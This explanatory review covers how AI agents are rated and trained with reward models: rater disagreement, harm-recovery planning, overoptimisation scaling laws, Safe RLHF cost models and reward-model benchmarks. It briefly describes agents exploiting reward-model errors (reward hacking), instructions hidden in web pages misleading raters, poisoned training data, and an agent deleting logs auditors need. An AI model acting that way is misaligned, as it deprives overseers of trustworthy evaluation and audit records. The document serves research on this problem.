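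Mistakes are easier to correct when ratings come at the moment of choice. If an agent keeps deleting logs that auditors need, the operator can add a rule to the AI rater's instructions that applies from the next action. With a reward model, developers have to collect comparisons about such logs, refit the model, retrain the agent and check that nothing else got worse. A temporary instruction can help in the meantime, as when OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt before restoring the earlier version of the model.

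Ratings at the moment of choice also make disagreement easier to see. An operator who receives harm ratings of 10, 10, 90 and 90 can stop the action and ask why the raters disagree. An ordinary reward model gives one score, which hides the split. In the ideal case, these scores rank responses by Borda count. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that, like Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, predicts a range of scores for each response. On data with repeated human ratings, its predictions formed separate clusters more often when people disagreed more. Someone still has to decide what the agent should do when there are two clusters.

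Each method is open to manipulation in different ways. A description written for the occasion can mislead a live rater, as can instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. A reward model with fixed parameters cannot be bribed or worn down over weeks, but anyone who corrupts its training data influences every later decision. An agent in training can also learn to exploit the reward model's errors, even without an attacker. MONA removes the reward for tricks that take several steps, but not for tricks that work in a single step.

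### Ranking plans without training the agent

An operator can combine the methods by training a reward model and using it only to choose among an agent's proposals. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* for agents that had caused harm and needed to repair it. In one case, an agent has posted employees' private data in a public channel instead of the accounting team's private one. It could just delete the message, or also check who still has access and tell the people affected.

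The researchers first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare repair plans and explain their choices. They used 40 such responses to draw up eight criteria, including speed, likelihood of success, side harms and respect for the user's choices. A larger group then scored plans on these criteria and picked the better plan in each of 1,130 pairs. People generally favoured fast, narrowly targeted repairs over repairs that were thorough or would prevent a recurrence. Their priorities also varied with the situation: communication and the user's autonomy counted for more in mental health support, and speed for more in directing city traffic.

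Two people rated 130 of the pairs, with low agreement (kappa 0.15). If each position in the pair won about half the time, they agreed on 57.5% of pairs, against 50% expected by chance. Li and colleagues attribute the low agreement to real differences in what people value. That may be right, but many pairs may also have contained two equally good plans, and the study does not report whether raters gave the same answer when shown the same pair again.

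Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, as a reward model on these choices, then tested it on 50 tasks in a simulated Linux desktop. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten plans, the reward model scored them, and the agent followed the one with the highest score. In another version, GPT-4.1 compared the plans using the eight written criteria. People then judged the completed repairs. According to Bradley–Terry scores fitted to their choices, they preferred the reward-model version to the unaided agent 67% of the time, and the GPT-4.1 version 61% of the time.

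This is good evidence that planning and selection together help. It is weaker evidence that the reward model selects better than GPT-4.1. The gap between them implies that the reward model's version would be preferred only about 56% of the time, and the detailed significance tests compare each version with the unaided agent. The unaided agent received no written plan, so having any plan may explain part of the improvement. Testing a version that followed one of the ten plans at random would have shown how much of the improvement came from having a plan.

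This arrangement avoids some of the drawbacks of training. Developers can replace the reward model without retraining the agent, and an operator can read all ten plans with their scores before the agent acts. But the reward model still combines its raters' conflicting views into one number, and the system needs something else to detect the harm.

### Why the top-rated action is overrated

Random rating errors inflate the top rating, as persuasive descriptions do, even when raters are honest and unbiased. Suppose an agent has 16 possible actions whose true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and each rating adds an independent error that varies just as widely. The ratings then have a standard deviation of about 1.41 units. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top rating is on average about 2.5 units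 above the mean.

As with presentation effects, half of that lead is error on average, so the chosen action's true value is only about 1.25 units above average. An agent that knew the true values would gain 1.77 units.

This happens whether the 16 ratings come from people or from a reward model, but the remedies differ. If four people rate each action and err independently, averaging their ratings halves the error, and the chosen action's true lead rises to 1.58 units. Running the same reward model four times does not reduce the error, because it returns the same scores each time.

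Developers can instead train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten scoring components trained on the same data. Their scores for the same response had an average variance above 4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points. Some of this variation may be harmless, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so two models can agree on every comparison even if their scores are several points apart. Models trained on the same data can also share errors. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) concludes from earlier research that combining models makes them more robust but leaves some weaknesses that an agent can exploit.

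The same effect applies to harm limits. An action is more likely to pass a limit of 30 if raters have underestimated its harm, so the actions an agent takes are on average more harmful than raters judged them to be.

### Overoptimisation

In the example with 16 actions, a longer list would still improve the agent's choice, though by less than the ratings suggest. A reward model can do worse, because its largest errors may be on rare responses that its training data hardly included. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three responses.

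| Response | How often the model produces it | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward gives 60% of its weight to acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature that the third response has a lot of. It ranks the two common responses correctly, so a test on typical output would probably find nothing wrong. The average acceptability of a single random response is 0.74. If the model produces four responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, the average rises to 0.84, because the first response is usually the one chosen. With 16 tries the average drops to 0.76, and with 100 it is only 0.47, because by then the third response has usually appeared and been chosen.

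Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, named this effect and measured it in language models. Asking people would have taken a very large number of labels, so they used one reward model as a "gold standard" in place of human raters and trained other reward models on its judgments. As they optimised a language model against one of these imitations, the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then stalled or fell. Their formula for reinforcement learning is

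R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where R is the gain in gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and has disappeared completely at about 2.7 times that distance.

Some training methods skip the reward model and train the agent directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods' results well when GPT-4 judges the responses, so removing the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization.

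Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far an agent can safely move from its starting point with a given amount of data. They treat the problem as choosing from a list of items whose true values follow a bell curve. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true value cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

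In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the true values and p is the share of all responses that suit a given request. Picking the best of 16 gives a KL divergence of about 1.84, so when σ is 1 the limit is 1.92 units, slightly above the 1.77 that perfect ratings would achieve. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of pM, because a smaller K wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

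They tested this with a gold-standard model of 70 billion parameters and imitations of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new requests, they picked the best of up to 8,192 responses. The largest true gain grew approximately with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a relationship that explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest model. If the gain were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40%.

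The diminishing return is better established than the exact formula. For the smallest model, a plain logarithm explained 99.0% of the variation, and the difference between its fit and the square root's was too small to be meaningful, but the square root fitted significantly better for the larger models. No people gave ratings, and Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted existing responses without training an agent on the scores.

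Developers can slow overoptimisation by collecting new judgments as the agent changes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model helps, but less each time. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to overrate apologies, as some AI raters also do. The paper's remedy is to give the reward model information about the agent's internal state during training, so that the agent cannot keep exploiting one fixed pattern.

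Even with these remedies, the reward is not a reliable measure of how good the finished agent is, because training has distorted it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing the final system with human judgments kept out of training, along with adversarial requests and safety tests.

### Separate models for harm and helpfulness

A developer can use one score for overall quality or score harm separately. To train its chatbot Sparrow (2022), DeepMind asked raters which response they preferred and whether a response broke a specific rule, such as the rule against threats. It trained separate models on the two kinds of judgment.

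Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model on comparisons of harm. Comparisons cannot show at what point a response becomes too harmful, so raters also labelled each response safe or unsafe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out the resulting loss for each pair:

−log σ(c(more harmful) − c(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁c₁) − log σ(s₂c₂).

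Here c is the cost, and s is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term puts the two responses in order. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. Training then solves a constrained problem:

maximise average r − β × KL, subject to average c ≤ C,

where β sets the strength of the KL penalty and C is the highest average cost that the developers accept. During training, the method puts more weight on cost when the average is above the limit and less when it is below.

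The limit applies to an average, so it is weaker than a veto on each action. If 99 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero despite the one very harmful response. An operator who fears rare disasters would still need to check each action.

Later research has continued to train the two models separately. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends this approach to systems that handle images as well as text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims to satisfy the harm limit with high probability.

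*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces comparisons of harm with direct labels. Its reason is that when raters compare two harmless responses, the cost model must give one of them a higher cost. In one of its examples, which involves a jailbreak scene in a book, the older cost model scored harmless material 0.80 and classified it as unsafe, while the new one scored it 0.05. The developers chose this example themselves. The criticism also applies mainly to cost models that use comparisons alone, because Dai and colleagues' safety labels should in principle keep the costs of both harmless responses below zero.

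Some systems use a single score instead. An agent eventually has to weigh harm against benefit, and a single score can reflect how the right balance depends on the situation. Wiping a hacked computer destroys data, but it may be the best way to protect everyone else on the network. A separate harm model might block the wipe for that alone, while a rater who judges the whole action can take the attack into account. In the harm-recovery study, a single score learned from overall choices worked at least as well as a model that applied written criteria. With a single score, developers also need to ask raters only one question and don't have to decide where to set a limit.

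With a single score, enough apparent usefulness can outweigh any harm, and operators have no separate harm limit to tighten. Ratings of usefulness and harm may also share errors. *reward-lens* (2026) examined which parts of two reward models contributed most to their scores. In Skywork, which gives a single score, the ten most important parts were largely the same for qualities such as helpfulness and safety (average overlap 0.88). In ArmoRM, which models several objectives, the overlap was only 0.50 to 0.58. Two models are too few for a general conclusion, and shared parts are not necessarily faulty. Still, a separate limit is worth the extra labels when harm cannot be undone, and a single score can then rank the actions that pass.

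### How well reward models match people and one another

The best-known test of reward models, RewardBench, became too easy for leading models. Malik and colleagues built a successor with 1,865 requests in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model must score the one correct response above three faulty ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best model they tested averaged 84.1%, scoring 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without a particular letter.

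Results for one model can differ widely between tests. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 averaged 75.3% on *RewardBench 2*, while *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reports 94.3% for it on the original RewardBench. Choosing among four responses is harder than choosing between two, which explains some of the drop. But it also matched people's labels only 76.6% of the time on a third test, which covers subjective qualities such as clarity and formality.

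Agreement with people varies as much in more recent tests. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on pairs of responses where people clearly preferred one. The researchers' own proprietary model picked the preferred response in 72–88% of pairs, depending on the subject, and a public model in 57–71%. Both did best on mathematics, where people have more objective grounds for choosing. Predicting what suits a particular user is also harder. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), even the best frontier model scored no higher than 76% in any subject area.

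Reward models with similar test scores can also disagree with each other. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten leading open models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". The rankings differed markedly, even between models from the same developer. The models also tended to undervalue references to groups such as Jews and Black people, possibly as a side effect of training against harmful content. The researchers found similar biases in longer sequences. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) makes a related point in its title, and its five main models scored between 83.2% and 95.0% on the original RewardBench.

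A benchmark score is more useful for choosing a reward model that will rank an agent's options than one that will train the agent. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses to tasks such as mathematics and programming. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. When the researchers used 17 reward models for training, those with benchmark scores from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good language models.

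Training results fell sharply when developers built the reward model from a different starting model than the language model, even if both came from the same base model. They also fell when the reward model learned from different kinds of requests. Some of the highest-scoring reward models therefore gave little or no improvement. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse training results.

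These tests mostly use short written responses, whereas an agent's operator needs judgments of actions. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, had reward models and AI raters choose between two recorded runs of an agent that used software tools, and accuracy dropped sharply on long runs. Two people who checked a sample of the pairs agreed well, with kappas from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for refusing unsafe requests, compared with 0.15 for the harm-recovery plans. However, the researchers built many of the worse runs around specific faults and discarded ambiguous pairs, which gave people a clear reason to prefer one run that they would not have when comparing two reasonable repairs.
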